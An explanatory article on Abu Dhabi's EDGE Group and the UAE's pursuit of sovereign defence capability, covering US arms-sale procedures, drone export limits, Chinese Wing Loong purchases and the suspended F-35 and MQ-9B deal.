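# EDGE Group and the UAE's pursuit of defence self-sufficiency after US arms restrictions

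## What EDGE Group is and what defence self-sufficiency means

EDGE Group is an arms conglomerate owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, the main oil-producing emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It makes drones, missiles, armoured vehicles, naval vessels and electronic warfare equipment for the UAE's armed forces and, increasingly, for foreign ones. The government launched it on 5 November 2019. Commentators often present it as a response to US arms restrictions, which is partly right but does not fully fit the dates. The United States had declined for years to sell the UAE armed drones and the F-35 stealth fighter, but it offered both in 2020, after EDGE's launch, in a deal that then stalled over its conditions.

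EDGE was formed in 2019, mostly from existing companies. Abu Dhabi had merged 11 defence firms into Emirates Defence Industries Company (EDIC) in December 2014, with the state investment fund Mubadala holding 60 per cent. EDGE absorbed EDIC and two other holding groups, Tawazun and Emirates Advanced Investments Group. According to Defense News' *UAE launches Edge conglomerate to address its antiquated military industry* (2019), the new group had 25 subsidiaries, more than 12,000 employees and a combined annual revenue of $5 billion. EDGE (2019) put the count at over 25 entities. The group organised them into five clusters: platforms and systems, missiles and weapons, cyber defence, electronic warfare and intelligence, and mission support. Its armoured-vehicle maker Nimr, shipyard Abu Dhabi Ship Building and guided-weapons firm Halcon all predate it.

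Faisal Al Bannai, EDGE's first chief executive, came from outside the arms trade. FORCE's *An advanced technology conglomerate to transform UAE’s defence industry was unveiled recently* noted at the launch that he had founded Axiom Telecom, a large distributor of mobile phones, and the cyber security company DarkMatter. He became chairman in 2022 and also advises the UAE's president. Hamad Al Marar has been managing director and chief executive since January 2024.

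The latest figures come from *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (Iskandarani, 2026), an AFP report from August. EDGE has 19,000 employees and made $5 billion in sales in 2025, 70 per cent of them exports. Its workforce has grown by more than half since the launch, while its sales are roughly equal to the merged companies' revenue in 2019. The sales and revenue figures may not measure quite the same thing, so comparing them could understate EDGE's growth. The export share is more telling, because a company that earns most of its money abroad needs to rely as little as possible on other governments' permission to export. That is a different need from being able to arm its own country in a war.

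### Four freedoms

"Self-sufficiency" combines several needs. The more exact term is "sovereign capability", which means a state's power to make, use, modify and export a weapon without another state's permission. A state can have some of these freedoms without the others.

If Emirati engineers design and assemble a drone in Abu Dhabi around a foreign firm's engine, the UAE can fly it against whatever target it chooses. Its engineers can rewrite the guidance software, though they probably cannot alter the engine. Making more of the drones is less secure, because production stops once the supplier's government blocks engine shipments and the stock runs out. The UAE has the least control over exports. If the engine is a US defence article, American conditions on transfers to third countries still apply to it inside the drone, so Washington may have a say in a sale to, for instance, an African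 air force. The drone is marketed as "made in the UAE", but the UAE has perhaps one and a half of the four freedoms. Iskandarani reports that EDGE's engineering subsidiary EPI is building a 5,600-square-metre plant for micro-jet engines, and reducing this kind of dependence is one obvious reason to want such a plant.

Israel has only partial control over its F-35s. It has reportedly used them for strikes inside Syria, so it has the freedom to use them, and it has won unusual rights to fit its own electronics and weapons. But it cannot change the software code, to which the US government and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, keep exclusive access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Israel’s Qualitative Military Edge and Possible U.S. Arms Sales* (2020). Most other buyers also depend on an American-run computer network for maintenance and spare parts, and their fleets would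 soon become unusable without it. The freedom to use a weapon like this therefore lasts only as long as the supplier keeps it working.

Local production also helps against delivery delays, which can happen even where a foreign government has never refused a sale. In wartime a supplier's own forces take the factory output first, and "you might not receive the solutions that you've contracted before," Al Marar told Kamel (2025), in *Conflicts spark urgency for arms delivery amid exports push, Edge CEO says*.

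### How the United States sells a weapon

Large American weapons usually reach a country like the UAE as a Foreign Military Sale, in which the US government buys from the manufacturer and sells to the foreign government. (In the alternative, a direct commercial sale, the company sells under a State Department licence.) The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) sets out the procedure, which comes down to six steps:

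1. The buyer sends a letter of request, often after long consultation with US officials about what it may have. The form hardly matters. A handwritten letter will do, as Arabia, Lucas and Vassalotti (2023), in *Transfer of Defense Articles*, point out.
2. The executive branch decides. The State Department judges whether the sale fits US policy, and a Pentagon agency works out the price, schedule and terms. Other officials review which technology the buyer may safely receive.
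3. The administration notifies Congress. For the UAE the formal notice must come 30 calendar days before the offer. NATO members and five other close partners, Israel among them, wait 15.
4. The United States issues a letter of offer and acceptance, the document that lists the items and sets the terms. The sale takes effect when the buyer signs it and pays the initial deposit.
5. US agencies place the orders, and the manufacturer builds and delivers. This is the longest phase, and for a fighter aircraft it can take years.
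6. US officials monitor use after delivery. They visit sites, check inventories and report suspected misuse or loss, with closer checks on the most sensitive items.

The United States can impose conditions at almost any of these points. The technology review in the second step determines which version of a weapon the buyer gets and what is left out of it. The letter of offer contains standard terms on use and transfer to others, as well as monitoring requirements. Some sales carry much stricter terms. Pakistan had to accept a team of US Air Force personnel and contractors to monitor its F-16 fighters, partly to ensure it did not modify them or share their technology. In terms of the four freedoms, an ordinary Foreign Military Sale gives the buyer a qualified freedom to use a weapon, little freedom to modify it, and no freedom to export it without American consent.

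Opposition in Congress can delay an arms sale or change the package, even when it does not block the sale. The State Department informally notifies the two foreign affairs committees before giving formal notice, 20 to 40 days ahead for most major sales. If a member objects and places a "hold", the department generally does not go forward, although no law stops it. Congress can also pass a joint resolution to forbid a sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024), it has never successfully blocked one that way, because the president can veto the resolution and an override requires two-thirds of both chambers. Congress can also legislate against a sale at any time up to delivery, so the buyer still faces uncertainty after the letter is signed.

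The UAE saw this firsthand shortly before it founded EDGE. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip congressional review of some $8 billion in arms, mostly for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, during the war in Yemen. Both chambers passed resolutions against some of the sales, and President Trump vetoed them in July. The UAE got its weapons, but Emirati officials could reasonably have concluded that the next delivery depended on who was president.

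### Israel's qualitative military edge

Since 2008, US law has required the administration to determine that any notified arms sale to a Middle Eastern country other than Israel will not harm Israel's "qualitative military edge". The law defines this edge as Israel's ability to defeat any credible conventional threat from a state, a coalition or a non-state group, using superior equipment and suffering minimal damage and casualties. The reasoning is that Israel has much less land and a much smaller population than its potential enemies, so it has to make up the difference in quality.

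How officials apply the test is harder to see because they can classify their determination. When they do, the public notice includes a stock sentence saying that the sale leaves the regional balance unchanged. Past sales are more informative. Israel normally gets a new American weapon first. It received the F-15 fighter six years before Saudi Arabia and the F-16 three years before Egypt. When an Arab state later buys the same type, Israel tends to have a better version or the right to customise its own. If a sale still worries Israel, the United States offers it something in return.

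In one such bargain, the United States agreed in 2013 to sell the UAE advanced F-16s, and the Pentagon then announced refuelling aircraft, radars, missiles and tilt-rotor transports for Israel. (Israel later dropped the transports for lack of money.) An Israeli minister, Yuval Steinitz, acknowledged in 2020 that the UAE's F-16s were more advanced than Israel's own. Israel's military edge therefore concerns the overall balance of forces, and an Arab air force can own a better model of a particular aircraft. In practice, the edge gives Israel strong influence over the timing and contents of a sale. It restricted F-35 sales most, because in 2020 Israel was the only state in the region that flew the aircraft.

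### The aims stated in 2019 and 2020

At the launch, Al Bannai talked mostly about speed. He said EDGE would "disrupt an antiquated military industry generally stifled by red tape" and apply commercial technology to hybrid warfare, which combines regular force with cheaper and less open methods. Defense News reported that all its products would incorporate artificial intelligence. Cranny-Evans reported in *UAE combines defence manufacturers into new Edge group* that Al Bannai gave broader objectives at a press conference the same day: defence sovereignty, a base of knowledge for the time "after the last barrel of oil", and exports of advanced technology.

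Two weeks later, at the Dubai Airshow, he was more precise about the first of these. "Like many countries, on specific critical capabilities you want to have sovereignty," he told Cornwell (2019) of Reuters. Al Bannai was describing control over a chosen set of weapons, with the rest still bought abroad. He expected the UAE to keep buying American arms, according to OODA Loop's *The UAE, a major US weapons buyer, is building its own defense*, a summary of another outlet's report from the airshow. It has done so, spending more than $8 billion on US weapons since the war between the United States and Iran began in early 2026, Iskandarani reports, and it still relies on American Patriot and THAAD interceptors for its advanced air defence.

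Both airshow reports mentioned arms that the United States would not sell the UAE. Cornwell wrote that it refused to sell armed drones under a longstanding export policy, and that some European countries had recently blocked sales because of the war in Yemen. OODA Loop added the F-35 and attributed both US refusals to Israel's military edge. Cornwell's explanation of the drone refusal is safer to rely on, since OODA Loop was summarising someone else's work. In both pieces, the journalists mention the refusals as background, but Al Bannai's quoted remarks do not. Their absence from his quotes is weak evidence about his motives, because the head of a state company that wanted American partners had good reason not to criticise Washington in public. Lockheed Martin's regional chief had just welcomed EDGE as "a great opportunity".

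Cornwell's report gives other motives that would have justified a merger on their own. That summer saboteurs had damaged oil tankers off the UAE coast, and in September missiles and drones had temporarily knocked out half of Saudi Arabia's oil production. The United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. There was also an economic motive, to keep more defence spending at home. Analysts expected the UAE to spend $17 billion on defence in 2020, and only a fraction of its spending then went to local firms. That motive is older than EDGE. The Carnegie Endowment traces the Gulf states' interest in arms industries to the fall in oil prices in 2014, which revived plans for other sources of income, and to small states' wish to rely less on foreign arms.

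Outside analysts soon combined the two explanations. In December 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ranked EDGE 22nd among the world's arms companies by 2019 sales, the only Middle Eastern firm in the top 25. SIPRI researcher Pieter Wezeman called EDGE a good illustration of how "high national demand" and "a desire to become less dependent on foreign suppliers" were driving such companies, in a statement that TRANSCEND Media Service's *Global Arms Industry* reprinted. The merger, as an industrial policy, contributed almost nothing to the ranking, because EDGE existed for only eight weeks of 2019 and the sales were those of the companies it had inherited.

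The F-35 deal was still under negotiation when Wezeman made that remark. The administration had sent Congress its formal notices only on 10 November 2020, according to Janes, a year after EDGE's launch, and the UAE suspended the talks a year later, in December 2021. Neither the offer nor its collapse can therefore explain why Abu Dhabi founded the company. The earlier refusals could have played a part, because the UAE had been asking for the F-35 since 2014, the year it created EDIC.

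## US limits on armed drones and the purchase of Chinese Wing Loongs

The US refusal to sell the UAE armed drones had the clearest consequence of the American refusals that came before EDGE, because the UAE bought the drones from China instead. The refusal was based on limits that Western governments agreed in the 1980s to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, and which later turned out to cover large drones as well.

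### How a missile agreement came to cover drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement among supplier states to restrain exports of missiles and unmanned aircraft. The United States and six other countries announced it in 1987, and it now has 35 members, who apply its guidelines through their own export laws. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes two categories:

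- Category I includes any complete drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports and approve them only on rare occasions. They may not export factories for these drones at all.
- Category II includes less capable drones with a range of at least 300 km, which members may approve case by case.

The thresholds date from a Pentagon working group in 1983. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reproduces the group's reasoning. A nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The range threshold was the shortest distance that would interest military planners in Korea, the most compact theatre the group considered. Neither threshold depends on whether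 a drone is armed, so a large surveillance drone can fall into Category I and a small armed one into Category II.

The US limits on armed drones do not apply to piloted aircraft. The United States sold the UAE 80 F-16 fighters in 2000, and thousands of guided bombs for them, but would not sell it armed drones, which are slower and carry a much smaller load.

A presumption of denial can be overcome. Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state in charge of the policy, compared it to the presumption of innocence in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) and complained that most governments had treated it as a ban. The United States had set the presumption aside for Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all MTCR members. The UAE was not a member, and the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2018) described sales of Category I drones to non-members as "precluded".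 It suggested that the UAE might become eligible by joining, which Emirati officials said they were considering. On Ford's reading, membership helped a buyer's case but was not required. Washington could therefore have sold the UAE a Reaper without breaking the agreement, but chose not to.

Israel's role is poorly documented, but there is little sign that its objections stopped the US from selling armed drones to the UAE. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 report cites Israel's military edge as the obstacle to selling the F-35, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) as the obstacle to selling armed drones. Israel could still have objected if a proposed drone sale had reached the notification stage.

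The UAE had already settled for an unarmed American drone by 2013, two years before the Saudi-led intervention in Yemen began, so the war does not explain the original refusal to sell it armed ones. Nor did the war at first stop the United States from selling the UAE other strike weapons. In 2015 it sold the UAE precision-guided bombs for use against Islamic State and the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that the coalition was fighting. Congress later grew warier over both Yemen and Libya. American officials also worried that adversaries would get hold of the technology, according to *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* by Dent and Rumley (2025), who both used to work at the Pentagon.

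### The unarmed Predator XP

The United States did sell the UAE the Predator XP, a surveillance-only update of the Predator that it had licensed for a wider range of customers. Al Defaiya's *UAE Acquires 1st Predator XP System* (2013) reported that the manufacturer, General Atomics, announced the purchase in February 2013. The commercial sale was worth $197 million, and neither side disclosed how many aircraft it covered. The drones arrived in 2017, two years into the war in Yemen.

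Times Aerospace's *Middle East addicted to Game of Drones* attributes the drone's lack of weapons to the MTCR, saying that General Atomics had reduced its payload to comply. That can only be part of the explanation, since the MTCR categories do not depend on weapons. According to Ford, the United States also forbids the buyer of an unarmed drone to fit any weapon to it, American or foreign, without US permission. The UAE would therefore have needed that permission even to fit a missile bought from another country.

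### What the UAE bought from China

The Wing Loong is a family of armed drones from the Chengdu Aircraft Industry Group that closely resembles the Predator and the larger Reaper. The Wing Loong II, which China revealed in 2015, can carry up to 500 kg of missiles and bombs and fly for 32 hours, according to The Week (2019). That payload is at the Category I threshold of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). China is not an MTCR member, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines.

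The numbers are estimates. *Uninhabited Middle East* (2026), a chapter in a drone dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), gives approximate contract dates and minimum quantities. CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data* reproduces totals from SIPRI's arms transfers database. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) counted some of the drones while they were deployed.

| Purchase | Contract date | Number | How firm |
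|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Loong I | Around 2010 | 9 or more | IISS estimate; other accounts put the purchase after 2013 |
| Wing Loong II | Around 2017 | 3 or more; at least 9 by 2020 | Lower figure from IISS, higher from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya |
| CH-4, another Chinese armed drone | Around 2017 | Unknown | IISS only |
| All Chinese drones, 2008–2018 | Various | About 40 | Calculated from the UAE's 22.1 per cent share of 181 exports in CSIS's SIPRI data |

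The IISS quantities are minimums, so these figures are easier to reconcile than they look. SIPRI classed 163 of the 181 exported drones as capable of strikes. Even if all the other 18 went to the UAE, it would still have received about 22 armed drones by the end of 2018. A fleet of 20 to 40 is a reasonable guess.

Delivery dates are less clear. Defense.info's *UAV Sales to the Middle East* notes that neither China nor the UAE confirmed the Wing Loong II purchase, but that observers saw the aircraft at an Emirati air base. The Associated Press' *Chinese military drone sales hover over Middle East* reports that by February 2018 defence analysts believed the UAE was flying it.

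### Use in Yemen and Libya

Public information about the use of Chinese-built armed drones in Yemen is limited. According to The Week, a December 2018 study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found that both Saudi Arabia and the UAE had used them there.

Libya is better documented because UN experts were monitoring an arms embargo there. In May 2019 they were investigating "probable use" of Wing Loongs by the forces of Khalifa Haftar, the eastern Libyan commander whom the UAE backed, or by a third party helping him, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese-made missiles and drones used in Libya conflict, UN experts find*. Their main clue was a missile. Shephard Media's *Libya air strikes point to possible UAE involvement, says UN report* recounts that only China, Kazakhstan and the UAE had it in service, and that the experts were almost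 certain China had not supplied it to Libya directly. The experts' 2021 report held the UAE responsible for moving at least nine Wing Loong IIs from Al Khadim air base in Libya to a base in Egypt in February 2020, and classed the transfer as a violation of the embargo.

IISS cites reports of more than 800 drone strikes on Haftar's behalf between April 2018 and November 2019. The starting date is doubtful, because the UN experts wrote in May 2019 that nobody had identified the weapon in Libya before. The drones did not win Haftar the war. Turkey supplied the rival government in Tripoli with air defences that shot several of them down, and Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones helped stop his advance in 2020.

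Armed drones let the UAE carry out strikes where it would not have risked piloted aircraft, according to a CBS News report on the RUSI study.

### What a Chinese drone did and did not free the UAE to do

The largest gain from buying Chinese drones was freedom in how to use them. Buyers of American Category I drones must consult the US government periodically about their use, in addition to the usual monitoring after delivery. *Armed Drones in the Middle East*, a RUSI study by Bassiri Tabrizi and Bronk, calls China a "no-questions-asked exporter". Because the contracts are secret, that description is partly an inference from what buyers have done, but the UAE's record in Libya supports it. The UAE flew the drones in the war there while Libya was under a UN embargo, and three years later Binnie (2023) of Janes spotted a probable Wing Loong II on display at an Emirati exercise.

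The UAE may also have been freer to export Chinese drones, since it did not need American consent. It appears to have provided them to Ethiopia's government and to the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, though IISS cannot tell whether the UAE handed the drones over or operated them itself. In December 2018 an Emirati official told the Congressional Research Service that the UAE did not export Category I drones.

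The UAE gained little visible ability to make or modify the aircraft. China discussed a drone factory with Saudi Arabia in 2017, but it seems never to have materialised. Human Rights Watch documented the remains of a Blue Arrow 7, a Chinese missile, at Wadi al-Rabie in Libya. By late 2023 the UAE was fitting Emirati weapons to imported drones, but those were Turkish. The UAE has its own communications satellites, so it need not rely on another country for the links between long-range drones and their operators. A Wing Loong operator depends on China for spare parts, munitions and software updates much as a Reaper operator depends on the United States, although China attached fewer conditions at the time of sale.

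### Did American refusals hand the market to China?

Many American analysts think US limits on armed drones led Middle Eastern governments to turn to suppliers like China. Dent and Rumley argue that the shift came after repeated rejections from Washington. CSIS calls the policy self-defeating because it drew partners towards China without preventing them from getting drones.

China supplied 153 armed drones to 13 countries in five years, while the United States sold five in ten years, all to Britain, according to SIPRI figures in the South China Morning Post's *China sells arms to more countries*. A Foreign Affairs study summarised by DroneXL (2020) tracked 18 countries between 2011 and 2019 and found that 11 bought armed drones from China.

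Faster delivery is a more plausible reason than price for the UAE's choice of a Chinese drone. The Predator XP took four years to arrive, whereas the UAE seems to have been flying the Wing Loong II within about a year of ordering it. *China fills gap left by US in Middle East military drone market*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that Chinese models were significantly cheaper, but the UAE had agreed to pay $197 million for American drones that could not fire weapons, so a low price was probably not its priority.

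The lack of alternatives probably mattered more than either. IISS notes that for many years only China, Israel and the United States had mature drones of this class. The UAE had no diplomatic relations with Israel until 2020, so an American refusal left only China. According to Defense.info's summary of the RUSI study, the UAE bought Wing Loongs partly for prestige and partly to persuade the United States to sell it armed Predators and Reapers. If that is right, the refusal did cause the purchase, but the UAE still preferred American drones and was using the purchase as leverage to get them.

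IISS estimates that the UAE ordered its first Wing Loongs around 2010. If so, it turned to China before it agreed to buy the unarmed Predator XP, so dissatisfaction with that drone cannot explain the order. An earlier American refusal could still have prompted it.

American refusals to sell armed drones helped whichever competitor could supply them. For most of the 2010s that was China, but its advantage proved temporary. IISS reports dissatisfaction with the early Chinese drones and a wish not to depend on one supplier, and it lists 60 Turkish Bayraktar TB2s for the UAE from around 2022.

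The refusals can also be defended. American reviews of arms sales are supposed to keep US weapons out of wars like Libya's, and a Reaper sold to the UAE in 2015 might have ended up there. Ford would answer that American drones at least come with conditions. It is unclear how much those conditions would have achieved, since the UN panel also lists an Emirati flight into Libya in March 2020 by a C-17, an American-made military transport.

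### How Washington loosened the rules

In March 2018 the first Trump administration proposed changing the MTCR to treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II, reasoning that slow aircraft are poor nuclear delivery vehicles. MTCR decisions require consensus, and after more than two years of meetings some members had still not agreed.

On 24 July 2020 the United States acted alone, using its "national discretion" to treat a selected group of these slower Category I drones as Category II (Ortagus, 2020, *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*). The change applied to the Predator and Reaper, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. It removed the presumption of denial, though officials still reviewed each sale. A few months later the administration offered the UAE the MQ-9B.

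The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy and in January 2025 allowed more flexibility for Category I sales to partners with strong export controls. On 15 September 2025, the second Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter jet exports. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025) named the UAE among the countries that could benefit, although the change's most immediate effect was to clear the way for Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9s. Another rule eased Commerce Department controls on some drones in August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*.

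US officials openly cited Chinese competition as a reason for these changes, but not in the main announcements. The 2020 press statement referred to "current technological realities" and the needs of allies. Ford was blunter in a paper published the same day, warning that rigid rules risked turning the agreement into "a marketing tool" for China and Iran. In 2025 the State Department wrote of American competitiveness and "opening new markets", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Shift in Drone Export Policy to Open New Markets, State Department Says* (2025). An anonymous official told Reuters that the aim was to stop ceding the drone market to Turkey and China, as Kuramitsu (2025) noted in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

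The UAE has not yet received an armed American drone under the looser rules. IISS reports that the country has received unarmed versions of the MQ-9, though IISS's list of selected Gulf purchases does not include them. Talks on the armed model continue, according to IISS, which also warns that Gulf manufacturers could lose orders if their governments start buying American drones.

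## The F-35 and MQ-9B deal: the offer, the conditions and the suspension

In November 2020 the United States offered to sell the UAE the F-35 and the MQ-9B, a large armed drone, both of which it had long refused to supply. The UAE signed for both in January 2021, suspended the talks that December, and has received neither.

### The package

The Trump administration notified Congress of the F-35 sale on 9 November 2020 and of two linked sales, of drones and munitions, the next day.

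| Part | Contents | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| F-35A | Up to 50 aircraft, 54 engines, training, spare parts, software and support | $10.4 billion |
| MQ-9B | Up to 18 "weapons-ready" drones with sensors and radars | $2.97 billion |
| Munitions | 802 medium-range air-to-air missiles and more than 4,000 bombs, among other weapons | $10.0 billion |
| Total | | $23.37 billion |

The figures come from the F-35 notice in the Congressional Record's *Arms Sales Notification* (2020) and from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *United Arab Emirates MQ-9B Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2020) and *United Arab Emirates Munitions, Sustainment and Support* (2020). The usual total of $23 billion leaves out a revised notice for $490 million of Sidewinder missiles.

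Aircraft, engines and other major equipment made up $5.8 billion of the F-35 estimate. The other $4.6 billion would have paid for support such as training, software and American technical help. The package also included access to a reprogramming centre in the United States, where foreign operators update the databases of the jet's electronic warfare system. To add a new Iranian radar to those databases, the UAE would have had to go through the American centre. Under the test of four freedoms, the F-35 would have given the UAE very little sovereign capability, even though it was a far better aircraft.

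### From the Abraham Accords to the signed letters

The Washington Institute's *Unpacking the UAE F-35 Negotiations*, by the former Pentagon adviser Grant Rumley, says Emirati officials were asking for classified briefings on the F-35 as early as 2011. In 2017 they reportedly wanted 24 of the jets. Concern about preserving Israel's military edge was the obstacle, and it eased on 13 August 2020, when the UAE and Israel announced that they would normalise relations in the first of the Abraham Accords.

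Officials gave different accounts of whether the jets were part of the bargain. Israeli media reported that the UAE had made normalisation conditional on a large American arms package, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office denied that Israel had consented to such a package. Anwar Gargash, an Emirati minister of state, said that the F-35 was not an explicit condition but that the agreement should remove "any hurdles" to it. The treaty does not mention an arms deal. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2026 that the administration had pledged the weapons in support of normalisation, which seems a fair reading.

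Bloomberg reported the UAE's formal request on 25 September, and the administration sent the notices to Congress less than seven weeks later. The Congressional Research Service noted at the time that former Obama administration officials objected to the pace, saying consultations with Israel over a single weapon had typically taken several years. The UAE had reportedly also asked for the EA-18G Growler, a US Navy jet that jams enemy radars, but the November notices did not include it.

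Opponents in the Senate forced votes in December on resolutions to block the jets and the drones. The resolutions failed by 47 to 49 and 46 to 50, almost along party lines, according to Wrigley and Abramson (2021, *UAE Arms Sales Survive Senate Vote*). Opponents were concerned about Israel's military edge, the wars in Yemen and Libya, and the speed of the process. Winning the Senate votes would have changed little, since the House never took up its versions and President Trump could have vetoed the resolutions. The Senate had only declined to block the sales, although the UAE Embassy's *The UAE and the F-35* describes the result as a Senate vote "to approve the sales".

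The UAE finalised the letters of offer and acceptance on 19 January 2021, the day before Joe Biden's inauguration. According to *United Arab Emirates Embassy in Washington, DC Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021), the letters confirmed the costs, technical specifications and expected delivery schedule.

### The review and the Emirati letter

The Biden administration paused the sale for review, partly because of the UAE's ties to China and partly because of the war in Yemen. It cleared the sale in April 2021, but the signed letters had evidently not settled everything. The State Department said it was still discussing "Emirati obligations before, during, and after delivery", as quoted in The National's *UAE acquisition of F-35s on track as negotiations with the US continue*.

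On 14 December 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE had written to Washington to abandon the deal. An unnamed Emirati official partly confirmed this in an AFP report, published by SpaceWar as *UAE protests 'onerous' Biden conditions for jet-fighters* (2021). The official said the UAE would "suspend discussions to acquire the F-35" because of "technical requirements, sovereign operational restrictions and cost/benefit analysis".

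The UAE therefore suspended the talks. Breaking Defense (2025) later wrote that the Biden administration had frozen the deal indefinitely over Chinese technology in Emirati networks, but that better describes the pause in early 2021 than the suspension at the end of that year. The day after the Emirati statement, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States was prepared to go ahead, according to Business Standard's *Blinken says US ready to move forward with sale of F-35s*. His offer was not a concession, because Washington could still insist on terms that Abu Dhabi would not accept.

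Accounts differ on how final the UAE's decision was. The official spoke of suspending discussions and mentioned only the F-35. The Congressional Research Service says the UAE Air Force sent the Pentagon a letter withdrawing the letters of acceptance for both the F-35 and the MQ-9. An unnamed Emirati official had told Breaking Defense much the same in December 2021, according to The War Zone. Withdrawing acceptance goes further than suspending talks, because it leaves the buyer with no agreed price or delivery schedule to return to. The withdrawal also explains why the drone sale stalled, although the public argument was mostly about the jets.

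### What the United States asked for

Neither government has published the disputed terms. What outsiders know comes from a few official statements and a good deal of anonymous briefing.

By most accounts, the main American demand was that the aircraft be protected from Chinese intelligence. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said on the record that US requirements for protecting defence equipment were "universal, non-negotiable and not specific to the UAE". AFP's quotation from him does not mention China. The claim that Washington wanted specific safeguards against Chinese espionage comes from unnamed US officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The War Zone acknowledged that the precise measures were unclear. The "technical requirements" mentioned in the Emirati statement are probably these safeguards.

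The Arms Export Control Act restricts every buyer of American weapons to purposes such as internal security, legitimate self-defence and UN-backed operations. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Biden administration's conditions probably also included a guarantee that the UAE would not use its F-35s in Libya or Yemen, but no official confirmed this. The Emirati phrase "sovereign operational restrictions" shows that the UAE objected to some limit on how it could use the jet.

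Such a guarantee would have had precedents. In 1981 Saudi Arabia agreed to use its American AWACS radar aircraft only for defence and not to fly them outside its borders without Washington's consent. In 1978 the Carter administration had relayed a Saudi promise not to base F-15s at Tabuk, the air base closest to Israel. In 1975 Jordan rejected limits on where it could put American air defence missiles, saying they affected "its national dignity", but it later accepted them. The UAE had more reason than most buyers to resist a geographical limit, because it had recently flown its Chinese drones in Libya.

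Assurances about Israel were a requirement of the US law on its military edge. The Pentagon's F-35 notice said the sale "will alter the regional military balance", instead of the usual statement that the balance would not change.

Analysts suggested ways to limit the effect, such as weaker sensors or no external fuel tanks. The F-35's combat radius is about 590 nautical miles, roughly half the distance from the UAE to Israel, though the UAE owns tankers that could refuel it in flight. There is no public evidence that the signed letters included any of these limits. Israel mostly sought compensation from Washington, reportedly including 25 more F-35s and early delivery of refuelling aircraft. It had accepted the sale by the time the talks broke down, so its concerns probably did not cause the suspension.

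### How a phone network could expose a stealth aircraft

In 2019 the UAE agreed that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, would supply its 5G infrastructure and start building hundreds of masts. US officials warned that a dense Huawei network near an F-35 base could track the aircraft passively, meaning without sending out any radar signal of its own. A stealth aircraft still reflects radio waves. Its shape and coatings reduce what returns to the radar that is looking for it, and an adversary that could measure the remaining reflections would know better how to detect it. In principle the tracking would work like this:

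1. Masts around the base transmit all the time, and some of their signals bounce off aircraft that are taking off or landing.
2. Receivers elsewhere in the network pick up some of the reflections, including energy that the jet's shape has deflected away from the original transmitter.
3. Someone with hidden access to the network collects these traces and matches them to known flights. Location data from the phones of pilots and ground crew help to show who is on duty and when a flight is likely.
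4. Over hundreds of flights, the traces add up to a record of how the aircraft reflects radio waves and how its operators use it.

US officials described this as a possibility and have not shown publicly that anyone has done it. It would be most plausible near a runway, since 5G works best over short distances.

The data the jet collects may be a more serious risk. Andreas Krieg of King's College London said in C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks, and how the UAE is trying to balance* that the aircraft would not share its data over the phone network in flight, but that crews would download a second-by-second record of the flight to ground servers after landing. If Chinese companies ran those servers or had access to the buildings, they might be able to copy the record. Records of exercises against Russian or Chinese equipment would be especially valuable. Emily Harding of the Center for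 Strategic and International Studies added that Chinese law lets the government demand anything that passes through Chinese business channels. The Pentagon had warned in the 2020 notice that an advanced adversary with knowledge of the jet's hardware and software could develop countermeasures or build something similar.

A related worry was Khalifa port, north of Abu Dhabi, where US intelligence agencies assessed in 2021 that China might be building a secret military installation. Officials did not explain publicly how it would endanger the F-35. Most likely, Chinese personnel could run specialised receivers there, out of Emirati sight, and record the radar and radio emissions of passing aircraft. Such equipment could be far more sensitive than a phone mast. In early December 2021 Gargash said that the UAE had stopped the work because of American concerns, although he maintained that the facilities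 "were not really military".

Some facts count against the American argument. US Air Force F-35s had been flying from Al Dhafra Air Base in the UAE since April 2019, according to the Wilson Center, so F-35s were already exposed to any Huawei masts nearby. South Korea also flies the F-35 while using Huawei equipment. The Pentagon determined in November 2020, a year after the Huawei agreement, that the UAE could protect the technology about as well as the US government. These points weaken the concern about passive tracking more than the concern about flight data, which the US Air Force presumably keeps on its own systems.

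### The case for each side

The UAE could reasonably question whether the deal was worth the price. It would have paid $10.4 billion for jets that it could not reprogram alone and might not have been free to fly in wars it chose to fight. It might also have had to remove Huawei equipment from everything its armed forces used, which Harding called "expensive but doable". The UAE had already joined six American-led military coalitions, hosted thousands of US troops and halted the work at the port. It also wanted to remain a commercial hub for both the US and China, and Rumley thought it probably saw China as insurance against an American withdrawal from the region.

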